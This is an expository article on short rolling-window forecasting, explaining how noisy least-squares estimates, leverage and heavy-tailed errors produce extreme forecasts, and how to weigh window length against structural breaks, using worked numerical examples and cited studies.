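# Short rolling windows in time-series forecasting: unstable estimates, extreme forecasts and error averages decided by a few outliers

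## How rolling-window forecasts are made and scored

Time-series forecasting predicts future values of a quantity, such as inflation, retail sales or the volatility of a share price, from its past values and sometimes from other variables. Most methods use a model whose coefficients the forecaster estimates from data. In a rolling-window forecast, the forecaster uses only the most recent observations and re-estimates the coefficients at every date as new data arrive. The practice is common in economics and finance, where relationships change over time and a recent sample may describe the present better than one that goes back decades. But a short window contains little information, so its estimates are noisy and occasionally badly wrong.

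### The procedure

The window length, W, is the number of observations used in each estimation. After choosing a model and a value of W, the forecaster follows these steps.

1. Take the last W observations.
2. Estimate the model's coefficients from them by least squares: choose the coefficients that make the sum of squared gaps between fitted and actual values as small as possible.
3. Put the latest data into the estimated equation and compute a forecast of the next observation (a one-step-ahead forecast).
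4. When the outcome arrives, record the forecast error, which is the outcome minus the forecast.
5. Add the new observation to the window, drop the oldest one, and return to step 2.
6. At the end, turn each error into a loss, such as its square, and average the losses.

In symbols, Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Quantitative methods in finance*, writes the estimate at date $t$ as

$$\hat\beta_t = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_{s=t-W+1}^{t} (y_s - x_s'\beta)^2,$$

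where $y_s$ is the value of the series at date $s$, $x_s$ holds the predictors for that date, and $\beta$ holds the coefficients.

The simplest model has one coefficient, a constant, whose least-squares estimate is the average of the values in the window. With the series 9.6, 10.0, 10.1, 12.0 and a window of three, the forecast of the fourth value is the average of the first three, 9.9. The fourth value is 12.0, so the error is 2.1. The window then drops 9.6 and adds 12.0, and the next forecast is the average of 10.0, 10.1 and 12.0, which is 10.7.

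Researchers usually run this loop on historical data. Rossi's (2021) survey, *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, describes the exercise as mimicking what a forecaster would have done in real time. The imitation fails if a forecast uses data from after the date it is meant to be made, which can easily happen by accident. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, warn that smoothing or normalising the whole series before splitting it leaks information from later data into the estimation sample.

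### Two models that recur

The first-order autoregression, or AR(1), gives the next value as a constant plus a slope times the present value:

$$y_{t+1} = c + \phi\, y_t + \varepsilon_{t+1},$$

where $\varepsilon_{t+1}$ is the part that the present value does not explain. With a constant of 5 and a slope of 0.5, a present value of 12 gives a forecast of 11. Estimation needs pairs of neighbouring values, so a window of W values supplies W − 1 pairs.

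The HAR model (heterogeneous autoregressive model) is a regression of tomorrow's volatility on today's volatility and on its averages over the past week and month. Corsi introduced it in 2009. Audrino and Chassot (2024), in *HARd to Beat*, write it as

$$RV_{t+1} = c + \beta^{(d)} RV_t + \beta^{(w)} RV_t^{(w)} + \beta^{(m)} RV_t^{(m)} + \varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

Here $RV_t$ is the logarithm of the day's realised volatility, which sums squared price changes within the day, and the other two predictors are its averages over 5 and 22 trading days. The model has only four coefficients, and re-estimating it daily takes almost no computing time. *Realised Volatility Forecasting* (2021) applies the loop to models of this family for 23 stocks. It uses least squares on a window of 2,046 observations, forecasts the next day, then moves the window forward one day. This took 36,892 regressions, or 1,604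 for each stock.

A window of 2,046 days is long compared with the HAR windows in the earlier studies that Audrino and Chassot list, which range from 22 to 2,000 trading days. "Short" has no fixed meaning in days or months because it depends on what is being estimated. Twenty observations may be plenty for a mean but very few for a regression with four coefficients.

### Fixed, expanding and rolling estimation

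The rolling window is one of three standard ways to choose the data for each estimation, and Stata's tutorial *Tests of forecast accuracy and forecast encompassing* describes all three. In fixed estimation, the forecaster estimates the model once, on an initial sample, and uses those coefficients for all later forecasts. In expanding estimation, often called recursive in the literature, the sample keeps the same starting point and grows with each new observation. In rolling estimation, the start and end of the sample move forward together.

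In the small series above, the fixed scheme still forecasts 9.9 after 12.0 arrives. The expanding scheme averages all four values and forecasts 10.425, and the rolling scheme forecasts 10.7. The new value moves the rolling forecast most because it makes up a third of the rolling sample but only a quarter of the expanding one. This difference in weight is much larger in a long series. After 500 observations, a new value has a weight of 1/500 in an expanding mean but still one third in a three-observation window.

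Forecasters can also re-estimate less often than at every date. Audrino and Chassot compared re-estimation schedules for HAR models across 1,445 US stocks from 2016 to 2021 and found substantially larger errors when they re-estimated every two or five days instead of daily.

Fixed-origin evaluation is different from fixed estimation. In a fixed-origin evaluation, the forecaster splits the data once and makes all the forecasts from that one date. With fixed estimation, the forecaster keeps the old coefficients but can still make a new forecast at every date, using fresh data in the predictors. A single origin is a weak basis for judging a method. Svetunkov (2025) notes in *Rolling Origin* that a poor model may do best on one split merely because of outliers or a shift in the level of the series. Moving the origin forward, as the six steps do, tests the method at many dates.

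### Why anyone discards old data

Forecasters drop old observations because coefficients change over time; if they never changed, this would waste data. Vansteenberghe gives the example of a stock's beta, its sensitivity to movements of the whole market, which shifts as the firm's debt and mix of business change. In macroeconomics, coefficients that reflect people's expectations can shift when policy does. In Rossi's example from currency markets, the gap between British and American interest rates tracked the swings of the pound against the dollar somewhat better than a forecast of no change up to the end of 1990, but seems to have lost its predictive power after that. A regression on the whole history would mix the two periods, and its coefficients would not describe either one.

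A regression with a separate constant and slope at every date has 2T unknowns for T observations, so infinitely many combinations of coefficients would fit the data perfectly. A rolling window avoids this by treating the coefficients as constant over the last W dates and letting them differ from one window to the next. Choosing W therefore means making an assumption about how fast the coefficients change.

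Clark and McCracken (2004) explain in *Improving Forecast Accuracy by Combining Recursive and Rolling Forecasts* that data from an earlier regime can bias the estimates, while a smaller sample makes them more variable, and that both problems increase forecast errors. They also note that forecasters in finance tend to use rolling windows while those in macroeconomics tend to use all the data, perhaps because financial series are often much longer, so dropping early data does less harm. Most practitioners in retail forecasting, like macroeconomists, prefer an expanding window, especially for short series, according to *The cost of ensembling* (2025). A short rolling window therefore makes sense only where the forecaster has reason to distrust the older data.

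### Scoring the forecasts

A loss function converts each forecast error $e_t$ into a penalty. Squared loss is $e_t^2$ and absolute loss is $|e_t|$. Doubling an error doubles its absolute loss and quadruples its squared loss. Over $n$ forecasts the usual summaries are

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum e_t^2, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\text{MSE}}, \qquad \text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum |e_t|.$$

Forecast errors can be summarized by the mean squared error (MSE), its square root, or the mean absolute error. Taking the square root returns the MSE to the units of the series. The median absolute error is the middle value when the absolute errors are sorted by size.

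Suppose the series continues with 10.3, 10.1, 9.9 and 10.2. The three-observation mean then produces five forecasts.

| Window | Forecast | Outcome | Error | Squared loss | Absolute loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6, 10.0, 10.1 | 9.9 | 12.0 | 2.1 | 4.41 | 2.1 |
| 10.0, 10.1, 12.0 | 10.7 | 10.3 | −0.4 | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| 10.1, 12.0, 10.3 | 10.8 | 10.1 | −0.7 | 0.49 | 0.7 |
| 12.0, 10.3, 10.1 | 10.8 | 9.9 | −0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
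| 10.3, 10.1, 9.9 | 10.1 | 10.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The MSE is 1.18, the RMSE is 1.08, the MAE is 0.84 and the median absolute error is 0.7. The first date accounts for three quarters of the total squared loss and half of the total absolute loss.

An MAE of 0.84 may be good for one series and poor for another, because some series are much harder to predict. Forecasters therefore compare a method's error with that of a benchmark, a simpler method run on the same dates. The simplest benchmark is the naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value and can be hard to beat. If a series is a random walk, meaning that each value equals the previous one plus unpredictable noise, the naive forecast is the best available, and Hewamalage and colleagues note that any method that appears to beat it does so by chance. Other common benchmarks are the AR(1) and the rolling mean. Rossi uses a twenty-year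 rolling mean to judge forecasts of the return on shares over safe assets.

On the five dates in the table, the naive forecast has an MSE of 1.33, an MAE of 0.86 and a median absolute error of 0.3. The rolling mean has a lower MSE and MAE but a clearly higher median absolute error. Five forecasts are far too few to rank two methods, but the measures disagree in the same way in real evaluations.

Papers often report a method's error as a ratio to the benchmark's, so a value below 1 means the method's errors are smaller. *Broken Adaptive Ridge in High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressions* (2026) reports such ratios for a method designed for models with many variables, with an AR(1) as the benchmark. For 1990–2019, under expanding estimation, the method's RMSE ratio is 0.87 and its MAE ratio 0.89 at a horizon of one period. At twelve periods, the RMSE ratio is 1.37 but the MAE ratio is only 1.07,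 a pattern that a few very large errors would produce.

Some researchers report a median score to limit the effect of a few extreme forecasts. *A Three-Variable Benchmark for Post-GFC Covered Interest Parity Deviations* (2026) uses R-squared to score forecasts of pricing gaps in currency markets for many combinations of currency and maturity. R-squared compares a model's squared errors with the variation in the data, and it is negative when the forecasts are poor enough. Because a few combinations had very poor forecasts in particular years, the paper uses the median across combinations, which was positive in 13 of 15 years.

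### Three things called outliers

Forecasters use the word "outlier" for an unusual data point, forecast or outcome. The small series contains all three, and each needs different treatment.

An unusual observation is a data point inside the estimation window that lies far from the rest. Once 12.0 has entered the window, it keeps the forecasts at 10.7, 10.8 and 10.8, although the series has gone back to about 10. When it drops out, the forecast falls to 10.1 at once, although nothing notable happened that day. Vansteenberghe describes the same jumps in regression coefficients whenever an influential observation enters or leaves. The forecaster should first check for a recording fault and correct any that turns up. If the value is genuine, an estimator that limits the influence of single observations may help. But only the later values show that 12.0 was a one-off. On the day it arrives, it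 could just as well be the first value at a new, higher level, in which case the forecast should move towards it quickly.

An extreme forecast, by contrast, comes from a faulty estimate. Suppose an AR(1) is fitted to the window 10.0, 10.1, 12.0. The window contains only two pairs of consecutive values, (10.0, 10.1) and (10.1, 12.0), so the least-squares line passes exactly through both, with a slope of 19 and a constant of −179.9. From the present value of 12.0, it forecasts 48.1 for a series that has never left the range from 9.6 to 12.0. The mean of the same window gave a harmless forecast of 10.7. No one would estimate two coefficients from two pairs in practice, but milder versions of the problem occur in windows of ordinary size. Cleaning the data does not help when every observation is correct. The remedies are a steadier estimate or a rule that catches the forecast before anyone uses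 it. Such a rule can work because 48.1 is visibly implausible before the outcome is known.

The remaining case is an outcome that no method foresaw. When 12.0 first appeared, the three-observation mean missed it by 2.1, the naive forecast by 1.9, and an AR(1) fitted to the three previous values by almost the same amount. The recession of 2007–09 was a much larger event of this kind. Rossi compares three-quarters-ahead forecasts of US output growth from the Federal Reserve and from a survey of professional forecasters, and both substantially under-predicted the depth of the fall. A large error on such a date does not show that the estimate was defective, and filtering the forecasts would not have prevented it. The date still belongs in the record, because deleting it would make every method look safer than it was. The forecaster can report how much of the average loss comes from that date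 and check whether the methods being compared differed there or all missed by about the same amount.

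## Why a short window produces extreme forecasts

The autoregression fitted to 10.0, 10.1 and 12.0 forecasts 48.1 because its slope is 19. Adding the earlier value 9.6 to the window gives three pairs, (9.6, 10.0), (10.0, 10.1) and (10.1, 12.0), and lowers the slope to about 2.93 and the forecast to about 16.9. The new forecast is still well outside the range of the series, but it misses the next value, 10.3, by 6.6 instead of 37.8.

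### Division by a small spread

The least-squares slope is a ratio:

$$\hat\phi = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sum (x_i-\bar x)^2}.$$

Each $x_i$ is a value of the series, $y_i$ is the value that follows it, and the bars denote averages over the window. The denominator measures how widely the predictors are spread. With two pairs, the predictors are 10.0 and 10.1, the numerator is 0.095 and the denominator is 0.005, so the ratio is 19. Adding the third pair multiplies the numerator by about 4, to 0.41, but multiplies the denominator by 28, to 0.14.

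The forecast is even more extreme because 12.0 is the last value in the window. It enters the numerator of the slope as the outcome of the last pair, but it is missing from the denominator because no value has followed it yet. A jump on the last date can therefore increase the slope without increasing the denominator, and the forecaster then multiplies this steeper slope by the same high value.

This happens in longer windows too, in a milder form. For an autoregression without a constant, *The Asymptotic Efficiency of Improved Prediction Intervals* (2009) gives the approximate bias of the least-squares slope once the last value is known. The bias is about $(k^2-3)\phi/n$, where $k$ is the number of standard deviations between the last value and the mean of the series, $\phi$ is the true slope and $n$ is the number of observations. With a true slope of 0.8 and 20 observations, the estimate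 is on average about 0.12 too low when the last value is at the mean, and about 0.24 too high when it is three standard deviations away. The forecast also depends heavily on the slope when the last value is that far from the mean.

### Noise and estimation error

Even a forecaster who knew the true coefficients would miss the next value by the noise $\varepsilon_{t+1}$. Estimation adds a second error. Pesaran and Timmermann (2003), in *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks*, separate the two, and for a first-order autoregression the forecast error is

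$$e_{t+1} = \varepsilon_{t+1} - \left[(\hat c - c) + (\hat\phi-\phi)\,y_t\right].$$

Suppose the small series really had a constant of 5 and a slope of 0.5. The best forecast from 12.0 would then be 11. The outcome of 10.3 is 0.7 below that because of noise, and the fitted line's forecast of 48.1 is 37.1 above it because of estimation error. Together they make the forecast error of −37.8.

The constant is too low by 184.9 and the slope too high by 18.5. These errors nearly cancel in the middle of the window, so at a present value of 10.05 the fitted line is only about 1 above the true one, but at 12.0 it is about 37 above.

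Moderate noise can produce an error of 18.5 in the slope when the two predictor values are close together. Under the assumed coefficients, the noise was 0.1 in the first pair and 1.95 in the second, a difference of 1.85. Least squares divides this difference by the distance between the predictor values, which was 0.1. If they had been 1.1 apart, the same noise would have changed the slope by only about 1.7.

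Future noise is independent of everything in the window, so the expected squared forecast error is the sum of the expected squares of its two parts. One is the noise variance $\sigma^2$, which no choice of window can reduce. The other depends on how much information the window contains about the coefficients and on where the present value lies.

### Leverage

Leverage, $h$, measures how far the current predictors lie from those in the window, relative to the spread inside the window. With a constant, one predictor and $m$ pairs,

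$$h = \frac{1}{m} + \frac{(x_0-\bar x)^2}{\sum (x_i-\bar x)^2},$$

where $x_0$ is the present value. With several predictors, $h = x_0'(X'X)^{-1}x_0$, where the rows of $X$ hold the predictors for each date in the window. If the predictors are fixed and the noise has constant variance, the variance of the forecast error is

$$\sigma^2(1+h).$$

In the two-pair example, the predictors average 10.05 and the present value is 1.95 above that, so the leverage $h$ is 0.5 + 3.8025/0.005, or 761. With three pairs, it is 0.33 + 4.41/0.14, or about 32. The standard deviation of the forecast error is $\sqrt{1+h}$ times that of the noise, or about 28 times with two pairs and under 6 times with three. If the present value had been 10.05, the leverage with two pairs would have been only 0.5.

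The forecaster can compute $h$ before the outcome arrives, because $h$ depends only on the predictors. In an autoregression, $h$ is only a guide, because the predictors are earlier outcomes and holding them fixed also fixes most of the noise.

Pesaran and Timmermann quote an approximation that avoids this difficulty for windows that are not too short. If the present value lies $k$ standard deviations from the mean of the series, the expected squared error is about $\sigma^2[1+(1+k^2)/n]$. With 20 observations, this is 1.05 times the noise variance when the present value is at the mean, 1.25 times when it is two standard deviations away and 1.5 times when it is three away. The average over all dates is 1.10 times the noise variance, which understates the risk on unusual dates, though none of these figures is as extreme as the three-value example.

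### How the error depends on W and p

Breiman and Freedman (1983) asked how many variables a forecaster should put into a regression, in a paper titled *How Many Variables Should Be Entered in a Regression Equation?* They studied predictors that follow a normal distribution and are independent from one observation to the next. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2020), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, restate their result and extend it to regressions with more predictors than observations. With $p$ independent normal predictors, no constant and $W$ observations, each consisting of an outcome and its predictors, the expected squared forecast error is

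$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{p}{W-p-1}\right)\quad\text{for } W\ge p+2,$$

and it is infinite at $W=p$ and $W=p+1$. The fraction is the average leverage of a new observation.

The table gives the result for four predictors, with the noise variance set to 1. The last column uses a lower bound from *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2019). For any distribution of the predictors, the expected squared error of least squares is at least $\sigma^2[1+p/(W-p+1)]$.

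| W | Expected squared error, normal predictors | Lower bound, any predictors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | infinite | 3.00 |
| 6 | 5.00 | 2.33 |
| 10 | 1.80 | 1.57 |
| 20 | 1.27 | 1.24 |
| 60 | 1.07 | 1.07 |

Lengthening the window from 6 observations to 10 removes four fifths of the estimation error, while going from 20 to 60 lowers the total error by only 0.20. The estimation error depends on how many more observations than predictors the window contains. When the two numbers are equal, the regression fits the window perfectly, as Vansteenberghe points out, and therefore reproduces the noise as well.

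Once $W$ is well above $p$, the two columns nearly agree, so normal predictors are close to the easiest case. Other distributions can be much worse. Mourtada explains this by the leverage of each observation within the sample. If a few observations have high leverage, they largely determine the fit, and the estimate varies more.

The same formula shows when an extra predictor helps. Anything left out of the regression acts as additional noise, so including a useful variable lowers $\sigma^2$ but raises $p$. Adding a fifth predictor to a regression with four improves the expected squared error only if it reduces the noise variance by more than a fraction $1/(W-5)$, which is 20% at $W=10$, about 7% at $W=20$ and under 2% at $W=60$. A variable with a real effect can therefore make forecasts from a short window worse. Breiman and Freedman concluded that the best number of predictors is a small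 fraction of the number of data points.

### Heavy tails from normal data

An infinite expected squared error means that large errors are frequent enough, and large enough, for the squared errors to have no finite average, even though each forecast is finite. This can happen even when every predictor and noise term is normally distributed, because of the distribution of the estimated coefficients. That distribution follows from facts that Belkin and colleagues use in their proof.

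Given the predictors in the window, the error in coefficient $j$ is normal with variance $\sigma^2 v_j$, where $v_j$ is the $j$-th diagonal entry of $(X'X)^{-1}$. Across windows, $v_j$ varies. For independent normal predictors with variance 1, the matrix $(X'X)^{-1}$ follows what statisticians call an inverse-Wishart distribution, and $1/v_j$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $W-p+1$ degrees of freedom. That is the distribution of a sum of $W-p+1$ squared standard normal variables. Writing $\nu=W-p+1$ and $Z$ for a standard normal variable independent of the sum,

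$$\hat\beta_j-\beta_j = \sigma\frac{Z}{\sqrt{\chi^2_\nu}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\nu}}\,t_\nu.$$

The coefficient error therefore follows a scaled t distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom.

A very large error occurs when the chi-squared variable is close to zero, which requires all $\nu$ squared normal variables to be small at once. This happens fairly often with $\nu=2$ and hardly ever with $\nu=17$. When $a$ is large, the probability of an error larger than $a$ is roughly proportional to $a^{-\nu}$, so $\nu$ is the tail index. Doubling $a$ makes such an error about $2^\nu$ times rarer. The estimation error in the forecast has the same tail index, because it is a coefficient error multiplied by the length of the current predictor vector, and a normal vector is seldom very long.

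Moments of order $\nu$ and above are infinite. From this the thresholds follow:

- The expected absolute error is finite from $W=p+1$.
- The expected squared error is finite from $W=p+2$.
- The variance of the squared error is finite from $W=p+4$.

With four predictors and $W=5$, $\nu$ is 2. The error in any one coefficient is then below 0.58 noise standard deviations in half of all windows, so a forecaster looking at a typical window would see nothing wrong. But the error exceeds 3 standard deviations in about 5% of windows, 10 in 0.5% and 30 in 0.06%. At $W=20$, it exceeds 3 standard deviations in fewer than one window in a million.

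At $W=6$ the expected squared error is 5.00, but the variance of the squared error is still infinite, so even a long record of forecasts may give a poor estimate of that 5.00. At $W=8$ the variance becomes finite, but the average squared estimation error, given the predictors in the window, still has a standard deviation across windows of about 94% of its mean. In large models this variation mostly averages out. Li, Xie and Wang (2020), in *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator*, derive the distribution of the same quantity when $W$ and $p$ are both large. For 100 normal predictors and $W=200$, their formula gives a standard deviation of about 2% of the mean. $W$ is twice $p$ in both cases, so the ratio alone is a poor guide to how much a small model's error will vary between windows.

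Heavy tails also arise when the predictors aren't normal. For two or more predictors of any distribution, Mourtada proves that the sample variance in some direction falls below a fraction $t$ of its true value with probability at least $(ct)^{W/2}$, where $c$ is a fixed number. So a window of any length can have almost no spread in some direction, though this is rarer in longer windows.

### Predictors in real time series

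The formula for independent predictors does not apply exactly to a time series, because neighbouring predictors are usually similar and, in an autoregression, today's outcome is tomorrow's predictor. Magnus and Pesaran (1989), in *The Exact Multi-period Mean-square Forecast Error for the First-order Autoregressive Model*, computed the exact expected squared error for the model in the example, a first-order autoregression with a constant and normal noise.

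A one-step-ahead forecast from this model has a finite expected squared error only if the window contains at least five values. With the three or four values in the example, the expected squared error is infinite, and with three, even the average forecast error does not exist. The thresholds would be the same for a regression on independent normal predictors. With a constant, one such predictor and $m$ pairs, the slope error has $m-1$ degrees of freedom, so its expected square is finite only with at least four pairs, which require five consecutive values.

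The next table compares the exact results for a stationary series with two simpler calculations, again with a noise variance of 1. The first is the usual approximation, $1+2/(n-1)$. The second treats the predictor as independent and normal, which gives $(1+1/m)(m-2)/(m-3)$ with $m=n-1$.

| Values in window (n) | Usual approximation | Independent predictor | Exact, slope 0 | Exact, slope 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
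| 10 | 1.22 | 1.30 | 1.28 | 1.37 |
| 15 | 1.14 | 1.17 | 1.16 | 1.23 |
| 20 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.17 |

Dependence has a modest effect. Even with ten values and a slope of 0.9, estimation adds only 37% to the noise variance on average. A simple autoregression on a window of ordinary length is therefore unlikely to produce forecasts like 48.1. Extreme forecasts are more likely when the model has many coefficients relative to the length of its window or the noise is not normal.

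The risk of an extreme forecast also grows with the forecast horizon. To forecast $s$ steps ahead, the model applies its slope $s$ times, so an error in the slope compounds. Magnus and Pesaran show that the expected squared error is finite only if the window has at least $2s+3$ values, so a forecast twelve steps ahead needs at least 27. With ten values and a true slope of 0.9, the expected squared error three steps ahead is 4.36, compared with 2.47 when the coefficients are known.

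Short windows make estimates of positive autoregressive slopes too low on average. Sørbye, Nicolau and Rue (2020), in *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes*, quote an approximate bias of $-(1+3\phi)/n$ when the model includes a constant. With 20 observations, a true slope of 0.9 would be estimated at about 0.72 on average. For a model without a constant, *The Asymptotic Efficiency of Improved Prediction Intervals* gives a bias of about $-2\phi/n$ for least squares and about $-3\phi/n$ for the Yule-Walker estimator, even though the two estimators differ by only one squared term in the denominator.

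A slope estimate that is too low pulls the forecast towards the mean of the window, so this bias does not by itself produce extremes. It also doesn't make forecasts too high or too low overall, because forecasts that are too low when the series is above its mean offset those that are too high when it is below. Pesaran and Timmermann cite a result that forecast errors average zero if the noise is symmetric and the expected forecast exists.

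The scatter of the estimates does more harm than their bias. Sørbye and colleagues simulated 10,000 series for each of 191 slopes between −0.95 and 0.95. With 15 observations, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the slope had an average squared error of 0.069, about four fifths of it from variance. Their correction removed nearly all the average bias but raised the variance from 0.055 to 0.084, so the overall error rose slightly. With 30 observations, the correction added almost nothing to the overall error.

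A slope above one implies that the series moves further from its mean at each step. Magnus and Pesaran note that least squares can give such an estimate even if the true slope is below one. A slope of 1.1 may have little effect on a forecast one step ahead, but over twelve steps it multiplies a deviation from the mean by 3.1, whereas a slope of 0.9 would shrink it to 0.28 of its size.

**Near-collinear predictors.** Predictors are near-collinear if one of them is almost a linear combination of the others. Least squares then estimates their separate effects imprecisely, and the individual coefficients may be large and of opposite sign. This need not make the forecast worse. Mourtada shows that replacing the predictors with linear combinations of them leaves the expected error of least squares unchanged, so the formula in $W$ and $p$ also holds for correlated normal predictors. But the forecast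 can be extreme when the current predictors break the pattern that held in the window.

Suppose two predictors have mean zero, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95, and the window has 20 observations. If both predictors now equal 3, leverage is roughly 0.5. If one equals 3 and the other equals 0, leverage is roughly 4.6, because the window contains almost no information about what happens when the two differ widely.

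The HAR model is vulnerable to this. Its monthly predictor is a 22-day average of volatility, and consecutive values share 21 of those days, so it may barely move within a short window. When volatility then jumps, the daily predictor rises sharply while the monthly one hardly changes. Over the following weeks, the monthly predictor may also move outside the range of values used to estimate its coefficient by least squares.

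The problem is worse for an indicator of rare events. Suppose the indicator equals one when an event occurs and zero otherwise, and each date has an independent 5% chance of an event. A window of 20 dates then has a 36% chance of containing no events, in which case least squares cannot estimate the effect. For a window of 60 dates, the chance is 5%. If the window contains only one event, that single date determines the coefficient, which then includes all of that date's noise.

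### An unusual observation passes through the window

In a rolling mean of the last $W$ values, a value $A$ above the rest raises each of the next $W$ forecasts by $A/W$. These shifts add up to $A$ for any window length, but a shorter window divides that total among fewer forecasts. The resulting errors are fewer and larger, and the sum of the squared shifts, $A^2/W$, is also larger.

In an autoregression, the value also changes the slope, and the effect depends on its position in the window. The table shows windows of four values as 12.0 moves through them.

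| Window | Slope | Forecast | Outcome | Use of 12.0 in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6, 10.0, 10.1, 12.0 | 2.93 | 16.85 | 10.3 | outcome |
| 10.0, 10.1, 12.0, 10.3 | −0.35 | 10.94 | 10.1 | outcome and predictor |
| 10.1, 12.0, 10.3, 10.1 | −0.50 | 11.15 | 9.9 | outcome and predictor |
| 12.0, 10.3, 10.1, 9.9 | 0.17 | 9.94 | 10.2 | predictor |
| 10.3, 10.1, 9.9, 10.2 | −0.25 | 10.04 | | none |

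The extreme forecast occurs on the first date, when 12.0 both steepens the slope and is the value from which the model forecasts. One date later, 12.0 has become a predictor, and the spread in the slope's denominator rises from 0.14 to 2.54. The slope turns negative because 10.3 followed 12.0, and the forecast returns to a plausible level.

The wider spread makes the estimate look more reliable than it is. In the second window, the pair (12.0, 10.3) has a leverage of 0.999, so raising its outcome by 1 would raise the fitted line at that point by 0.999. The line therefore passes almost exactly through that pair, and the other two pairs determine only its slope.

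The value leaves the window in two stages. First, the pair that has it as the outcome drops out, and the slope moves from −0.50 to 0.17. Then the pair that has it as the predictor drops out, and the slope moves to −0.25. A forecaster who looked only at the latest data could not explain either change and might mistake it for a structural break.

A burst of volatility affects the estimates for longer when the predictors include averages. In a HAR model, one day's volatility enters the monthly average on 22 successive dates, so a single burst influences 22 rows of the regression through that predictor alone. It can still affect the estimates after that day is older than every outcome in the window.

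### More predictors than observations

If the window has fewer observations than the model has predictors ($p$), infinitely many sets of coefficients fit it perfectly. A common choice is the minimum-norm solution, the set whose squared coefficients have the smallest sum. Its forecasts can be quite reasonable, but lengthening the window towards $p$ observations may make them worse.

Nakkiran (2019) examined this in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, using 1,000 independent normal predictors, a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and true coefficients whose squares sum to 1. Always forecasting zero would give an expected squared error of 1 above the noise variance. The formula of Belkin and colleagues gives the following values for the minimum-norm solution.

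| W | Expected squared error above the noise variance |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.19 |
| 990 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | infinite |
| 1,100 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 |

Up to about 900 observations, the gain from learning more about the coefficients outweighs the noise. Between 900 and 1,000, the noise outweighs the gain, and at 990 the forecasts are worse than always forecasting zero. Li and colleagues find the same pattern with 100 predictors. For some pairs of window lengths below 100, the 95% interval for the prediction error at the longer window lies entirely above the interval at the shorter one.

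Nakkiran explains that with few observations there are many perfect fits, some of which have small coefficients. At $W=p$ only one perfect fit remains, and it must reproduce every noise term, which usually requires very large coefficients. Near that point, each new observation also resembles a combination of the earlier ones, so it adds little information in a new direction. Least squares divides by that small amount, as it divided by 0.005 in the three-value example. Once $W$ is well past $p$, the fit no longer has to be perfect and the noise begins to average out. Penalising large coefficients, as ridge regression does, can remove the peak.

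*(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) tests such models on share returns, using 12-month rolling windows. The predictors are random Fourier features, which are randomly chosen sine and cosine functions of the original variables. Cross-validation, which tests each candidate penalty on large coefficients against held-out data within the window, selected the largest available penalty in more than two fifths of months, shrinking the coefficients almost to zero. With or without a penalty, the model did not improve on a benchmark based on the historical average return.

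## Choosing the length of the window

A longer window reduces the estimation error that produces extreme forecasts, but it also includes older data from when the coefficients may have been different. In simple cases the forecaster can calculate the length that balances these two effects. The calculation depends on quantities that nobody knows in practice, so most of the literature is about ways to estimate them or do without them.

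### A level that shifted once

Suppose a series fluctuates around a level with a noise variance of 4, the level rose by 1 ten periods ago, and the forecast is the mean of the last $W$ observations. If $W$ is above 10, the window contains $W-10$ observations from the old level, which pull the mean down by $(W-10)/W$ on average. Noise gives the mean a variance of $4/W$. The expected squared forecast error therefore exceeds the noise variance by

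$$\left(\frac{W-10}{W}\right)^2+\frac{4}{W}.$$

The first term is the squared bias, which is zero for windows of ten observations or fewer.

| W | Old observations | Squared bias | Variance | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 13 | 3 | 0.053 | 0.308 | 0.361 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.450 |
| 40 | 30 | 0.563 | 0.100 | 0.663 |

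Including three observations from before the break improves the forecast, but including ten makes it worse. The squared bias grows with the square of the share of old data, so it is tiny while that share is small, whereas the variance falls from the first extra observation. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) show in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* that the same is true for regressions, so the common practice of discarding everything before a break may not give the smallest squared error.

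With $n$ observations since the break, a shift of $\delta$ and a noise variance of $\sigma^2$, the best share of old observations in the window is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2n\delta^2}.$$

Here it is 20%, which means a window of 12 or 13 observations. For a shift of 2 it would be 5%, or about half an observation, and for a shift of 0.5 it would be 80%, a window of 50. If the formula gives 1 or more, the forecaster should use the whole history. The less noisy old data are compared with recent data, the more they are worth. In a regression, $\delta$ is the change in the coefficients multiplied by the current predictors, so the best length can differ from one date to the next even without a new break.

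Including the noise, the three old observations lower the expected squared error only from 4.40 to 4.36, or by less than 1%. A window of five raises it to 4.80. In this example, using a window that is much too short increases the error far more than using one that stops exactly at the break.

### A level that drifts

Many series have no single break. Suppose instead that the level follows a random walk, moving each period by a random step with variance $q$. The rolling mean misses the latest step entirely, misses a fraction $(W-1)/W$ of the step before, and so on down to $1/W$. Adding up the squares gives an added squared error of

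$$\frac{q}{W^2}\sum_{k=1}^{W}k^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{W}=q\left(\frac{W}{3}+\frac12+\frac{1}{6W}\right)+\frac{\sigma^2}{W}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $W$ to zero gives $W^2=3\sigma^2/q+\tfrac12$, so the best length is approximately

$$W\approx\sqrt{\frac{3\sigma^2}{q}}.$$

With a noise variance of 4 and a step variance of 0.04, the best window length is about 17, and the added squared error is 0.48. Windows of 10 and 30 both give 0.55, which raises the total squared error by less than 2%. Halving or doubling the best length raises the added error, excluding the constant $q/2$, by a quarter.

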